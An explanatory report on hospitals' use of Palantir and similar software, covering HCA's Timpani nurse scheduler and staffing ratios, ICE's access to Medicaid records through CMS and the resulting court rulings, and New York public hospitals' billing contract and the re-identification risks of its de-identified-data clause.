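HCA Healthcare's *Meet the Innovators* calls the scheduler a "rules-based logic algorithm". *Leveraging data & technology for transformative healthcare solutions*, from HCA's purchasing affiliate HealthTrust, says it uses machine learning. Both are probably right, because a program can learn to forecast patient numbers from past data and then build the schedule from rules people wrote.

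If a nurse gets six shifts in a row, the most likely cause is a missing or weak rule. Schedulers of this type usually have some rules that they can never break and others that they can break with a penalty to the schedule's score. If HCA puts a limit on consecutive shifts in the second group, the program could break it to avoid leaving a shift empty.

HCA says that managers review every schedule and that Timpani does not make decisions by itself. National Nurses United says Timpani moves staffing decisions from local managers to a central office in Nashville. Both accounts could be partly true, since a manager might be free to swap names on the monthly schedule but need permission to add a nurse on a busy night.

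### The tools in Cleveland and Tampa

The Cleveland Clinic's command centre mainly gives managers information. According to the clinic, two modules, Hospital 360 and Staffing Matrix, show nurse managers at four hospitals which beds are free and how many nurses each unit has, with projections for the coming shift, week or month. Managers used to collect this information by phone and in meetings. A third module helps plan operations in two surgical specialties. Staff say the tools save time and reduce last-minute changes, but the clinic's account includes no measured results.

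Tampa General, which is not an HCA hospital, uses Palantir's software to allocate staff and to help choose beds for patients. In June 2024 Tampa General Hospital (2024) announced that the time needed to place a patient had fallen by 83 per cent and that 28 per cent fewer patients were being held in the recovery unit after surgery. Tampa General Hospital (2025) repeated both figures eighteen months later, so they are probably an old result rather than an updated measurement. Neither announcement explains how the hospital calculated them. An 83 per cent cut would reduce an hour's wait to about ten minutes, which is a real gain if the patient goes to the right bed, but the figure does not measure that.

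A bad schedule at HCA can leave a whole ward short of nurses for a shift. In Tampa, a bad recommendation could put one patient in the wrong place. A wrong number on Cleveland's screen does harm only if a manager acts on it.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical ward, management's target is one nurse for every five patients. The forecast for tonight is 20 patients, so the schedule has four nurses, but there are actually 24 patients. Each nurse has six patients instead of five, which leaves ten minutes an hour for each patient instead of twelve.

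The table shows how the result changes with the target and the forecast. The software rounds up to a whole nurse each time.

| Target (patients per nurse) | Forecast | Nurses scheduled | Actual patients | Actual patients per nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 (correct) | 5 | 24 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 20 (four too low) | 4 | 24 | 6 |
| 6 | 24 (correct) | 4 | 24 | 6 |
| 7 | 20 (four too low) | 3 | 24 | 8 |

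A nurse can end up with six patients because the target was six and the forecast was accurate, or because the target was five and the forecast was too low. An audit that compared staffing with the target would find a problem only in the second case.

A forecast error can also be harmless. If the software forecasts 21 patients and 25 arrive, it is again four too low, but 21 patients already require a fifth nurse, so each nurse has five patients. Average forecast error is therefore a poor measure of safety. A better measure would be the number of shifts on which a ward fell below its staffing target.

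The effect of a forecast error on patients also depends on whether the nurse in charge can override the forecast quickly. If she can call in a fifth nurse before the shift starts, the error costs the hospital some money but doesn't affect patients. If she needs approval from a central office and it takes three hours, the four nurses have six patients each for a quarter of a 12-hour shift. If the office refuses, they have six each all night.

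Forecasts are sometimes too high as well, in which case a hospital can send the spare nurse home. If managers can easily send nurses home on quiet days but struggle to bring them in on busy ones, the ward will be short of nurses on average even if the forecast is right on average. A hospital can guard against this by scheduling for a few more patients than it expects, but then it sometimes pays for nurses it doesn't need.

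In a 2002 study of surgical patients at 168 Pennsylvania hospitals, Linda Aiken and colleagues found that each additional patient per nurse was associated with 7 per cent higher odds of dying within 30 days. The study compared hospitals that may have differed in other ways, and it measured typical workloads, so it cannot be used to estimate the risk from a single understaffed night. The finding is still a good reason to treat the target as a safety decision.

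### Why the software can cut less in California

California has had legal minimums for nurse staffing in hospitals since 2004. An ordinary medical or surgical ward must have at least one nurse for every five patients, an emergency department one for every four, and an intensive care unit one for every two. The minimums apply at all times, including during nurses' breaks.

Targets of six and seven would therefore be illegal on the invented ward. If the forecast were too low, the hospital would have to find a fifth nurse, move patients or stop admitting them. The law makes the hospital bear more of the consequences of a wrong forecast, though it doesn't make the forecast more accurate.

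Tennessee and North Carolina set no such number for ordinary hospital wards. Federal rules for hospitals that treat Medicare patients require "adequate numbers" of nurses, which leaves much of the decision to management. HCA could set a target of seven in Nashville or Asheville if it could defend that as adequate, and Timpani would then build schedules around it.

California's hospitals can still use software to cut nurses above the state's minimum ratios. The state requires extra nurses when patients are sicker than usual, but a scheduler could underestimate how many are needed. The ratios can also lengthen emergency department waits, because a hospital that can't find enough nurses may have to close beds.

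### What HCA says Timpani has achieved

HCA's most consistent claim is about managers' time. Becker’s Hospital Review's *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses’ schedules* reported on a talk by two HCA managers at a Palantir customer event in June 2023. They said Timpani had cut the work of making a schedule from 10 to 20 hours a month to one. HealthTrust later put the average at 15 hours before and three after, when 50 hospitals were using it. In June 2026 Schlosser, in *HCA Healthcare’s strategic approach to scaling artificial intelligence*, gave a figure of two to three hours per scheduling cycle. (Michael Schlosser is an HCA executive. His abstract does not name the tool, but it is presumably Timpani.)

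The saving was evidently smaller once the tool spread beyond the first few hospitals, but it is still large. Schlosser wrote that more than 1,000 nursing departments use the tool. If each saves 12 hours a month, that is about 12,000 hours a month in total, or the work of roughly 70 full-time managers. None of these sources explains how HCA measured the time, but the claim is plausible because computers are good at this sort of problem and managers would notice if the work had not become quicker.

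HCA also says it met 98 per cent of nurses' requests for particular days off. It doesn't explain how it measured this or give a figure for the old system, so it is unclear whether this is an improvement. Even if the figure is right, many nurses could still have a grievance. HCA said about 7,000 people used Timpani daily in April 2025. If each asked for four days off a month, the software would have turned down about 560 requests a month.

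Timpani could also assign shifts more fairly than a manager who favours some nurses. HCA says the software spreads experienced nurses more evenly across shifts, which should help new nurses and their patients. Kalli Lynch, who co-ordinates a newborn intensive care unit in Tennessee, told HCA's magazine that the app made it easier to enter requests and see who else was working. HCA chose the people it quoted, but their praise is plausible.

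HCA does not seem to have published the results that matter most to patients, such as how many patients each nurse had, or how many patients fell or died, before and after a hospital adopted Timpani. The figures on managers' time and days off cannot be used to judge the complaint that wards are short of nurses. Palantir has advertised its hospital software as a way to "see more patients at lower costs with the same or better quality". That could mean fewer empty beds and less paperwork, or fewer nurses per patient.

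### What nurses say, including at Mission Hospital

Rebecca Speas, a nurse in the cardiac unit at HCA's Mission Hospital in Asheville, North Carolina, said Timpani often recommends "a skeleton crew" and fails to consider nurses' specialised training. She spoke at the August protest covered in Cardinal & Pine's *Asheville nurses protest AI software at NC’s Mission Hospital* (2026).

But Mission does not use Timpani, according to its spokesperson, Nancy Lindell. Speas herself said managers had told nurses that it was not at their hospital yet. Her account is therefore about other HCA hospitals, and she did not say how she knew what happened there. Her account also contradicts HCA's claim that matching skills to shifts is one of Timpani's main features. Either could be right about a particular ward, because the software can only use the skills that someone has entered in a nurse's profile.

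Mission's nurses say they see the name Timpani when their scheduling app, HCA Inspire, updates or shows an error. National Nurses United treats the two as the same product, while Lindell said they are separate. According to HCA's magazine, the mobile version of Timpani is part of the Inspire app, which likely explains why the name appears. Nurses might therefore see it even if their hospital uses Inspire but doesn't build its schedules with Timpani.

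Lindell also said that Timpani does not use patient data. She probably meant individual records, since the software needs at least a count of patients to make a forecast. An HCA data scientist has described work on Timpani for maternity units, meant to give "each patient and phase of labor" the right level of care. That might need only a count of women at each stage of labour, but HCA should explain what data it uses.

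The most direct complaints appear in *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the technology industry. Wells and Park held focus groups with nurses and refined their findings in a workshop. El Financiero reported that nurses in the study said Timpani had made them work six shifts in a row. According to a Chinese news brief, 格隆汇's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026), they also said it had ignored requests for leave and once left an intensive care unit badly short of staff.

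Wells and Park open with a nurse called Susan, who spends a week looking for someone who can override the scheduling system. Susan is a fictional composite of real nurses' experiences, so her story is not evidence of what happened at any one hospital.

The intensive care complaint is the most serious because those patients can deteriorate within minutes. Focus groups are good for finding problems like this, but they can't show how common the problems are. The nurses were union members, who may be more critical than their colleagues but also have more protection if they speak up.

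### Studies of algorithmic staffing

No independent study seems to have tested Timpani or any other Palantir staffing tool. Research shows that similar software can work, at least in some settings.

Columbia Business School's *AI Driven Nurse Staffing Can Cut Costs and Maintain Patient Access* describes research on emergency departments, where demand changes by the hour. The researchers found that using predictions to set staffing reduced costs while maintaining the quality of care, which supports the general idea behind Timpani. But matching staffing to demand in an emergency department is a different problem from staffing a ward where management has set the target too high.

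*Delta Coverage*, a journal article, describes a program that has moved nurses between hospitals across a state since October 2021. It forecasts patient numbers, draws up an on-call list two weeks ahead, and helps managers decide 24 to 48 hours in advance whom to call in. In contrast with the nurses' fears, the program uses forecasts to send extra nurses to busy hospitals, which requires a pool of nurses who are available to move.

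LA General, a public hospital in Los Angeles, surveyed more than 1,100 of its staff before and after it introduced a new scheduling system. The share satisfied with their schedule rose from 46 to 54 per cent, and the share who thought scheduling was fair rose from 38 to 50 per cent. More inpatient nurses agreed that there were enough staff to provide good care. However, about half the staff were still not satisfied, and the survey has the same weakness as NHS England's figures because it is a before-and-after comparison. It is also unclear whether an algorithm builds the schedules.

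HCA could produce much better evidence about Timpani than this. It introduced the software in waves, so it could compare hospitals that already had it with similar ones still waiting for it. It also has experience with large trials of infection prevention. Its chief clinical officer, Michael Cuffe, told the American Medical Association that HCA tests ideas in 10 or 15 hospitals and expands them once it sees the effect on patient care "with absolute statistical certainty". Justice's article, *How HCA Healthcare uses scale to improve patient care*, quotes him and describes Timpani but includes no such result for the software, and HCA should publish any it has.

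### Bad software or too few nurses

Nurses complained about staffing at HCA long before Timpani. National Nurses United says its members had protested for years outside the Frist Gala, a charity event in Nashville, over cuts to staff and services. In Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, the union's president, Cathy Kennedy, traced its suspicion of staffing software to the early 2000s. Mission doesn't use Timpani, so the software can't be the cause of any shortage of nurses on its wards.

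HCA says it developed Timpani partly because of an industry-wide staff shortage. Wells and Park call the nursing shortage a myth. Valerie Jean, a nurse at an HCA hospital in Florida, said the answer was to hire more nurses and improve conditions. If a hospital has too few nurses to cover its shifts, whatever the cause, the program can only select which shifts to leave short or whom to ask to work more.

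After a bad shift, a hospital could find out which problem it had from its own records:

| Problem | What the records would show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast too low | Many more patients than predicted | Improve the forecast or schedule a spare nurse |
| Target too high | Staffing met the target, but nurses were overloaded | Change the target |
| Override too weak | The ward asked for another nurse and did not get one | Let the nurse in charge decide |
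| Too few nurses employed | Empty shifts when the schedule was posted | Hire more nurses |
| Bad rule or missing skill | Enough nurses, but too many shifts in a row or the wrong training | Correct the rule or the nurse's profile |

Only the first and last rows list faults in the software or the data people enter into it, so changing supplier would not solve the problems in the middle three.

Software can still make old problems worse. An executive who changes a setting in Timpani could affect more than 130 hospitals, while a manager's bad target harms one ward. A number may also be harder to dispute when it appears on a screen than when a manager has to explain it. Central control would also let HCA correct a mistake everywhere at once, if nurses had a reliable way to report it and someone at its Nashville headquarters acted on their reports.

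HCA also wants to use Timpani to recognise staff who pick up extra shifts or help on other units. Nurses might welcome this, but some may feel they can't refuse an extra shift if the software tracks how many they work. A hospital could also come to depend on their overtime instead of hiring more nurses.

### What a union contract can secure

New York City nurses won protections on the use of AI in the contracts they signed in February 2026, after a strike at several of the city's largest private hospitals. In November 2025, members of the New York State Nurses Association had told the City Council that private hospital systems were spending money on executives and AI while units remained understaffed, according to Scientific American.

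Mount Sinai, one of the hospital systems in the strike, uses Palantir's Foundry for data analysis and hospital operations, according to Popular Democracy and the American Friends Service Committee. AI protections there could therefore apply to Foundry without naming Palantir. Unlike a demand to drop Palantir, they would also remain useful if Mount Sinai changed supplier.

How much such protections help depends on their wording. A promise to consult nurses gives them a chance to object, but the hospital can go ahead anyway. A right to override the software is stronger, especially if the contract also bans punishing nurses who use that right. On the hypothetical ward, the most useful clause would let the nurse in charge call in a fifth nurse without approval from HCA's headquarters in Nashville.

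Nurses may get more from a contract clause that does not mention AI. A clause that fixes the number of patients per nurse works like California's law, because the software has to build every schedule around that number. New York nurses already have staffing standards in their contracts, and an arbitrator can order a hospital to pay nurses who worked short-staffed. That gives the hospital a reason to correct a forecast that is often too low. A limit on consecutive shifts would address the complaint about working six shifts in a row.

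A contract can also require HCA to disclose the information it has refused to release. Even without such a clause, a union can generally demand the information it needs for bargaining, and complain to the National Labor Relations Board if the employer withholds it. Timpani's staffing targets and forecast errors seem to qualify as information needed for bargaining.

HCA has less reason to agree to a fixed nurse-to-patient ratio than to promise consultation, because a ratio costs money on every busy shift. Nurses may have to strike or give up something else to win a ratio. National Nurses United represents nurses at only about a tenth of HCA's hospitals. If a hospital has no union and its state sets no ratio, HCA can set Timpani's staffing target without negotiating with the nurses.

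## Medicaid records and immigration enforcement

The nurses who marched to ICE's San Francisco offices feared that their hospitals' software would help the agency find immigrants. ICE has obtained Medicaid insurance records on millions of people since June 2025, but the known transfers came from the federal government, not from hospitals. Palantir's known role is to supply ICE with an app that agents use to look up addresses.

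### How ICE got access

States run Medicaid, and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), part of the federal health department, oversees it. California has to send CMS each Medicaid member's name, address, date of birth and immigration status every month, according to the state's *Statement from the Department of Health Care Services*.

CMS long refused to share Medicaid data with ICE for immigration enforcement. Since at least 2013, ICE also had a policy of not using the data for that purpose, and the government told patients so. In June 2025, CMS began sharing it. A formal agreement on 9 July gave ICE direct access to records on more than 78 million people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*.

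Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) that ICE seemed to want mainly the current addresses of people in the country unlawfully. But CMS, he wrote, had apparently given ICE "unfettered access to all information about all Medicaid patients", including citizens.

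The government first said it was making sure that only people entitled to Medicaid received it. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sues Trump Administration* replied that Congress funds emergency Medicaid for everyone, whatever their immigration status. Checking eligibility is also a poor reason to send addresses to an agency that makes arrests. By the end of the year, ICE was defending the policy more candidly, saying it needed up-to-date addresses for enforcement.

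### The states' lawsuit

Twenty states sued on 1 July 2025, and Kentucky and Wisconsin joined later. The main steps since then are:

| Date | Step | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2025 | First injunction | CMS may not share the 20 states' data for immigration enforcement, and ICE may not use it |
| 22 September 2025 | Extension | Kentucky and Wisconsin get the same protection |
| 29 December 2025 | New injunction | CMS may share five basic details about people who are in the country unlawfully |
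| 30 April 2026 | Hearing | The government agrees to stop using the 22 states' data for the time being |
| Late May 2026 | Temporary pause | Chhabria halts the sharing after officials admit to breaches |
| 3 September 2026 | Clarification | People with valid visas are off limits, and the two sides must negotiate over other groups |

None of these rulings permanently barred ICE from having Medicaid data. In August Chhabria saw nothing "categorically unlawful" in the health department giving it to immigration authorities. He objected that the agencies had dropped a long-standing promise without considering the damage to Medicaid or explaining why. They could fix that by producing an explanation, which they did in November.

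Chhabria allowed some sharing in a second *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), dated 29 December, because a federal statute says that information in any agency's records about immigrants' identity and location "shall be made available" on request. He let CMS share citizenship and immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number. He blocked everything else, including medical information, because the new policies were "totally unclear" about what ICE might take. CMS could not share even the permitted details if it could not separate them from the rest.

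That condition is hard to meet. *Palantir/ICE connections draw fire as questions raised about tool tracking Medicaid data* (Bove, 2026) quotes the health research group KFF as saying that researchers cannot isolate unlawfully present immigrants in the Medicaid data they receive. If CMS's data is similar, CMS cannot isolate them either.

The California Attorney General's *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) reproduces messages in which government lawyers said CMS had instead selected everyone its database listed as a noncitizen. That group includes green-card holders, who live in the country lawfully, so the selection was almost certain to break the order. ICE said it could filter the data afterwards and load only people with final deportation orders into its enforcement databases, but Chhabria had told CMS to separate the records before sending them.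 ICE could have exposed far fewer records by giving CMS a list of people with final orders and asking only for their addresses.

The errors continued in January 2026, when CMS sent ICE a file with data on millions of people, including some in the country legally. Another file, on refugees in Minnesota, included American citizens. According to NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026), CMS later accidentally sent ICE the larger file again while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit. ICE deleted it, but found a day later that half a dozen ICE users still had copies of the January version. An ICE official told the court that he knew of no other copies, but that it was technically difficult to promise there were none.

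The September ruling left open whether ICE could get the data of people with temporary permission to stay, such as those with Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA). Becker's' *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data* reported that Chhabria was sceptical about this. "They are here lawfully," he said. According to Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*, he ordered the states and the government to agree on the injunction's scope. By early December there seemed to be no public report of an agreement or a further ruling.

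The injunction covers data only from the 22 states that sued, so a patient in Florida or Texas has less protection than one in California. Other cases may change this. In a separate lawsuit in April, the National Health Law Program (2026), a legal advocacy group, complained that the government still had not disclosed the full scope of the sharing. But in September a New York judge refused to block a federal health department plan to share aid recipients' information with other agencies, including ICE's parent department, according to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*.

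### What ELITE does with an address

ELITE is a Palantir app that shows ICE agents the addresses of noncitizens who may be subject to deportation. The news site 404 Media revealed details of it in January 2026. According to Bove's account of that report, the app maps possible targets, assembles a dossier on each and gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address.

As a hypothetical example, ICE might have an eight-year-old address for a man with a deportation order, while a benefits record from last month lists an address across town. An app of this kind could rank the newer address higher and save agents a wasted trip, though Palantir does not seem to have published how it calculates the score. A high score would mean only that the man probably lives there. Agents could not learn from it whether he still has a deportation order or who else is at home.

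404 Media reported that ELITE draws on Medicaid data and other government databases. Government lawyers seemed to contradict this in February and March, when they told the states that ICE had not loaded the Medicaid data into any system its officers use. Both accounts could be true, because the lawyers were discussing data that ICE had requested under the December order, while ELITE might contain records that CMS sent in the summer of 2025, or records from states that did not sue. The states complained that ICE's later offer to delete data did not cover anything it received before 29 December.

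National Nurses United says ELITE finds people to arrest partly by using "improperly obtained Medicaid data". Court filings in July confirmed that Palantir received such data from ICE, in the January file on millions of people, but they do not show that the file went into ELITE. ICE staff sent the file over a Microsoft Teams chat, and Palantir says it has deleted the data on the government's instructions. When the states asked for proof, the government produced a redacted transcript in which ICE staff seem to ask Palantir to delete the file. The transcript supports Palantir's account, but an inspection of the company's systems would be much better evidence.

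Besides ELITE, Palantir supplies the case management software that ICE relies on for its daily operations. It also has a $30 million contract, running through 2027, for ImmigrationOS, a system to "track immigrants' movements". Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has defended decisions about such work by citing serious crime and national security, though Medicaid addresses can help ICE find any deportable person, whether or not they have committed a crime.

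### Through a claim to Medicaid

HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, is the main federal law on the privacy of health records. It applies to hospitals, insurers (including Medicaid), and contractors that handle records for them. It allows them to disclose records without the patient's consent for some purposes, including billing and, under certain conditions, law enforcement.

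For example, a woman who is in California unlawfully might go to an emergency department with appendicitis. The hospital helps her enrol in emergency Medicaid and submits a claim for the operation. She is now a member, so the state includes her address in its next monthly file to CMS, and CMS may be able to pass it to ICE.

Chhabria found in the December order that HIPAA's rules permit disclosure for immigration enforcement. He also noted that the Privacy Act protects only citizens and permanent residents.

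The transfer of Medicaid records to ICE is the route with the strongest evidence, because CMS has admitted using it. Removing Palantir from a hospital would not close this route, because the hospital would still bill Medicaid unless it or the patient covered the cost. A Palantir billing tool might find extra charges to add to the claim, but ICE wants the patient's address, which the state has from the enrolment form.

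A person already enrolled in Medicaid gains no privacy by staying away from hospital, because the state reports her address every month whether or not she sees a doctor. California's health department warns that cancelling coverage does not erase what immigration authorities already have. Only Congress, the courts or the agencies can stop immigration authorities from getting addresses this way.

### Through a legal demand on the hospital

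ICE could also ask the hospital directly for the woman's record. HIPAA generally permits a hospital to answer law enforcement requests but does not require it to, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2025). However, a hospital that ignores a court order risks being held in contempt.

Lawyers disagree about whether an administrative subpoena, which ICE can issue without a judge, is enough to obtain patient information. *HIPAA shields patient data from ICE* (Shryer, 2025) reports that Iliana Peters, a former federal privacy official, considers it insufficient on its own. A law firm's guide, *ICE at Health Care Facilities*, lists it as sufficient. The firm Warner Norcross + Judd says it can be enough if the information is relevant to a legitimate inquiry, the request is specific and limited, and de-identified data would not do. This intermediate position fits the text of the HIPAA rule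 best. Under it, ICE might be able to obtain one named patient's address, but probably not the records of every patient born in Honduras.

Where state law is stricter than HIPAA, state law prevails. New York hospitals may give patients' records to law enforcement only when another law requires it or a court has approved the demand, according to Nixon Peabody (2025). But the ACLU of New Jersey, a civil liberties group, points out that if a patient is listed in a hospital's directory, HIPAA lets the hospital tell anybody who asks for her by name where she is and how she is doing. Because a hospital cannot hand over information it does not have, the group also advises staff not to record immigration status in medical or billing records.

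There seems to be no public case of ICE using a subpoena to get a patient's record from a hospital. The nearest examples differ in important ways:

- In January 2026 ICE's parent department demanded employee records from a public hospital in Minneapolis, two days after a protest there over immigration agents, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *ICE subpoenas worker documents from Hennepin County’s public hospital* (2026).
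- In November a judge ordered New York City to obey a federal subpoena for information about people living in a Bronx homeless shelter, as Scripps News' *Judge orders Mamdani to comply with ICE records request in NYC* (2026) reported. A shelter's records do not normally have HIPAA's protection.
- Federal prosecutors have demanded hospital records on transgender children's treatment. Courts threw out at least eight of those subpoenas, according to *New York Hospital Faces Criminal Subpoena in Texas Over Trans Youth Care* (2026).

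The children's cases show that a hospital can refuse a federal demand and win. They also show that the government is willing to ask hospitals for whole groups of patients' records, so ICE could plausibly make a similar demand.

If a hospital dropped Palantir, ICE could still demand patient records from the hospital itself. A broad demand might take longer to answer if staff had to search several systems instead of one. ICE would also have one less company to approach, though it could still send demands to the companies that run the hospital's record system and cloud storage. Trujillo (2026), in *A List of ICE Subpoenas to Tech Companies*, warns that the known demands on technology companies are probably an undercount, since they usually become public only if a user fights one in court or the company reports it. A patient might never learn that ICE had sent a demand to her hospital's supplier.

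### Through Palantir

The nurses mostly fear a third possibility, that Palantir will transfer records from a hospital's system to ICE's. HIPAA forbids this unless the hospital has authorised it or the law requires it. A contractor may use patient records only as its contract and the law allow, so Palantir could face penalties and lose the hospital as a customer if it broke these rules.

Palantir says that "our customers control their own data and manage access to that data". It told NPR that its employees see a customer's data only to help integrate and analyse it. A spokesperson told The Intercept that the company does not use or share hospital data outside the terms of its contract. No public evidence contradicts this. ICE sent the January file to Palantir, whereas the nurses fear that Palantir will pass data to ICE.

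Critics reply that patients should not have to rely on the company's word. Beth Haroules of the New York Civil Liberties Union called it "reckless" to share hospital patients' personal data with a company so involved in deportations. Others object to contract terms that let Palantir use de-identified records, and point to research showing that the patients in such records are often easy to identify.

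The point about de-identified records is right in general but weak as an argument about ICE. Under HIPAA's standard method, a hospital or its contractor must remove street addresses along with names, so the records lack the detail ICE most wants. Even if an analyst identified the patient, ICE would need an address from another source, and it can already ask CMS for one.

Palantir's statement that "customers control their own data" is reassuring only if the customer is careful. The company said this about a file that its customer, ICE, should never have had and then sent over a chat app. A hospital employee with permission to export records could make a similar mistake. Nurses could test the risk by asking who at the hospital and at Palantir can export patient records, and whether an outside auditor checks the logs. A hospital can also ban sharing data with ICE in its contract, as New York's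 public hospitals did.

Removing Palantir would close this route once the company had deleted its copies of the data. There is no evidence that patient data has been transferred this way, but the change the nurses demand could still be worth making, because a leak of this kind would be very hard to detect or undo. It would not prevent the kind of transfer that has happened, so a hospital that dropped Palantir would be misleading immigrant patients if it told them their data was now safe from ICE.

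### Whether fear keeps immigrants from seeking care

Some patients evidently avoid care. In July 2025, Medicaid officials from four states and representatives of health-care providers gave evidence in the California case. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, they described widespread fear among immigrants, people leaving Medicaid, and less use of emergency and preventive care. Hospitals were also losing money because patients without insurance often cannot pay.

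These witnesses were well placed to notice such changes, though most worked for states that were suing. Chhabria accepted that the states were likely to suffer irreparable harm. The New York judge who ruled on the wider data-sharing plan in September found that the nonprofits challenging it had not shown such harm to aid recipients. The two findings do not contradict each other, because the cases involved different plans and evidence, but fear alone may not be enough to persuade a court.

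Much of the other evidence is prediction. The Economic Policy Institute's *HHS shares personal information on Medicaid recipients with immigration enforcement agency* says that fear "may" make immigrants and their citizen relatives less likely to get care. This is plausible, since a parent afraid to give an address may not enroll a child who is a citizen. But a hospital cannot use this prediction to estimate how many patients it will lose.

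Besides data sharing, people fear encountering federal agents at hospitals. In November 2026 federal agents blocked the ambulance entrance of White Memorial, a hospital in the Boyle Heights area of Los Angeles, and detained two protesters. LAist's *What ICE can and can’t do at White Memorial hospital* (2026) reported that families were asking whether it was safe to go there. The hospital belongs to Adventist Health, which has no known contract with Palantir. The agents outside probably deterred those families more than concerns about data sharing did.

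Researchers could try to separate these causes by comparing immigrants' enrolment and hospital visits in the 22 protected states with those in the other 28, before and after June 2025. If data sharing matters most, visits should have fallen further where no injunction applies. The comparison would need to account for immigration raids and federal Medicaid cuts, whose effects vary by state. It would also miss the effect on patients who do not know which states the injunction covers, and these may be most patients.

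## New York's public hospitals and the contract they let end

NYC Health + Hospitals runs more than 70 public hospitals and clinics in New York and treats over a million people a year. In November 2023 it hired Palantir to find services that its staff had provided but not billed, and by February 2026 it had paid the company nearly $4 million. In March the hospital system's chief executive, Mitchell Katz, told the City Council that it would not renew the contract in October. American campaigners present this as proof that they can win, although the contract was due to expire that month anyway.

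The software was cheap for a system this size. Payments to Palantir averaged about $1.8 million a year, while New York City Council's *Health and Hospitals* (2026) puts the system's budget for the 2027 financial year at $13.13 billion, about 7,000 times as much. The tool could have covered its price by finding a tiny amount of missed income, but the hospitals do not seem to have published how much it found.

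### How the software finds a missing charge

American hospitals bill insurers using a standard code for each service. If a doctor stitches a cut and nobody enters the code, the hospital isn't paid for the work, but the doctor's notes usually still mention the stitches. According to contract materials quoted by The Intercept, Palantir's software scanned patients' notes to "increase charges captured from missed opportunities".

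There seems to be no public technical description of the New York tool. Software of this kind generally works as follows, taking as an example a woman who goes to the emergency department with a cut hand:

1. The program collects the notes from her visit and the codes on the draft bill.
2. It looks for services in the notes. A simple program searches for words such as "tetanus", while a language model also takes account of the rest of the sentence.
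3. It compares the notes with the bill. Here the notes mention stitches and a tetanus injection, but the bill has a code only for the stitches.
4. It shows the gap to a billing specialist, with the sentence that supports the extra charge.
5. The specialist checks whether the insurer's rules allow a separate charge for the injection, corrects the bill and sends the claim.

If the note reads "tetanus booster offered, patient declined", a word search might suggest charging for an injection that nobody gave. A language model would usually avoid that mistake, but it could make others, such as treating a planned test as completed. A hospital that bills Medicaid for care it did not provide may have to repay the money and face penalties, so the specialist needs enough time to read the notes.

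A tool that looks only for missed income will not catch overbilling. The same comparison could also flag charges that the notes do not support, which would protect insurers and patients. It is unclear whether New York's tool did this.

The hospitals also wanted help with denials, insurers' refusals to pay. A program can search a patient's record for evidence that a treatment was necessary and draft an appeal. According to citymeetings.nyc's summary, *Impact of delayed insurance payments on hospitals* (2024), a witness told a council hearing that hospitals usually recover about 80 per cent of the money insurers deny. But payment can take six to twelve months or longer, and smaller hospitals may cut services or staff while they wait. Adam Shrier, a spokesperson for the hospital system, told The Intercept that insurers were increasingly using AI to review and deny claims.

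NYC Health + Hospitals (2025) announced that it had halved its denial rate over two years, saving $50 million in one financial year, and credited new internal processes and software from another company, MCG Health. This is another before-and-after figure, but it suggests that the hospital system could work on denials without relying entirely on Palantir.

Shrier said the hospitals used Palantir's technology only for billing. The nurses' complaints about bed placement and shifts therefore do not apply to this contract, but the privacy concern is greater than with a scheduling tool. A scheduler can work from a count of patients, whereas this software had to process doctors' and nurses' notes about them. Those notes can include details that are not needed to bill for a treatment such as stitches, including a patient's drug use, family quarrels or fear of deportation.

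### The clause on de-identified data

The contract allowed Palantir, with the hospital system's permission, to "de-identify PHI and utilize de-identified PHI for purposes other than research". PHI, or protected health information, is the legal term for identifiable health records covered by HIPAA.

The clause matters because HIPAA no longer covers records once a hospital or its contractor has properly de-identified them. A contractor may de-identify records for its own use only if its contract with the hospital allows it. After de-identification, mainly the contract and other laws limit what the contractor can do with the records.

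The limit to "purposes other than research" is strange because it appears to exclude a medical study, which might benefit patients, while allowing Palantir to test or improve a product. It does not mention AI, but training a model to recognise missed charges could plausibly count as such a purpose. The NHS contract in England bans this kind of use.

Campaigners leave out the permission requirement when they quote the clause, though it is an important safeguard. It is weaker if the hospitals gave general permission when they signed than if they had to approve each use. There seems to be no public evidence that the hospitals approved any use or that Palantir asked them to.

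The Intercept reported that such provisions are common in contracts involving health data. Popular Democracy and the American Friends Service Committee say the clause appears to be standard in Palantir's contracts, but they cite only the New York contract, so hospitals elsewhere would need to check their own.

### How someone can put a name to a record

HIPAA allows two ways to de-identify a record. An expert can certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. More simply, the hospital or contractor can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers and record numbers. The second method keeps only the year from dates and at most the first three digits of ZIP codes.

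The remaining details can still identify someone. For example, an analyst might be looking for a 52-year-old man from a particular part of the city among a hospital system's 200,000 inpatient stays in a year. The numbers below are invented.

| What the analyst knows | Share of remaining records that match | Records left |
|---|---|---|
| He was in hospital that year | | 200,000 |
| He is male | 1 in 2 | 100,000 |
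| He is 52 | 3 in 200 | 1,500 |
| He lives in one three-digit postcode area | 1 in 10 | 150 |
| He had pneumonia | 1 in 30 | 5 |
| *Or:* he broke his pelvis | 1 in 150 | 1 |

Pneumonia leaves five candidates, and the analyst would need another fact to choose among them. A broken pelvis leaves only one, so the analyst can now see everything else in that man's record. The match could still be wrong if he went to a different hospital or the analyst is mistaken about his age.

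Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, tested this with real patients in *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data* (2013). She paid $50 for a state file of nearly every hospital stay in Washington in 2011. It had no names but included patients' postcodes, diagnoses and hospitals. She then searched that year's newspapers for stories containing the word "hospitalized", which often named the victim of a crash or an assault. Of 81 cases in the news, 35 (43 per cent) matched exactly one record in the file.

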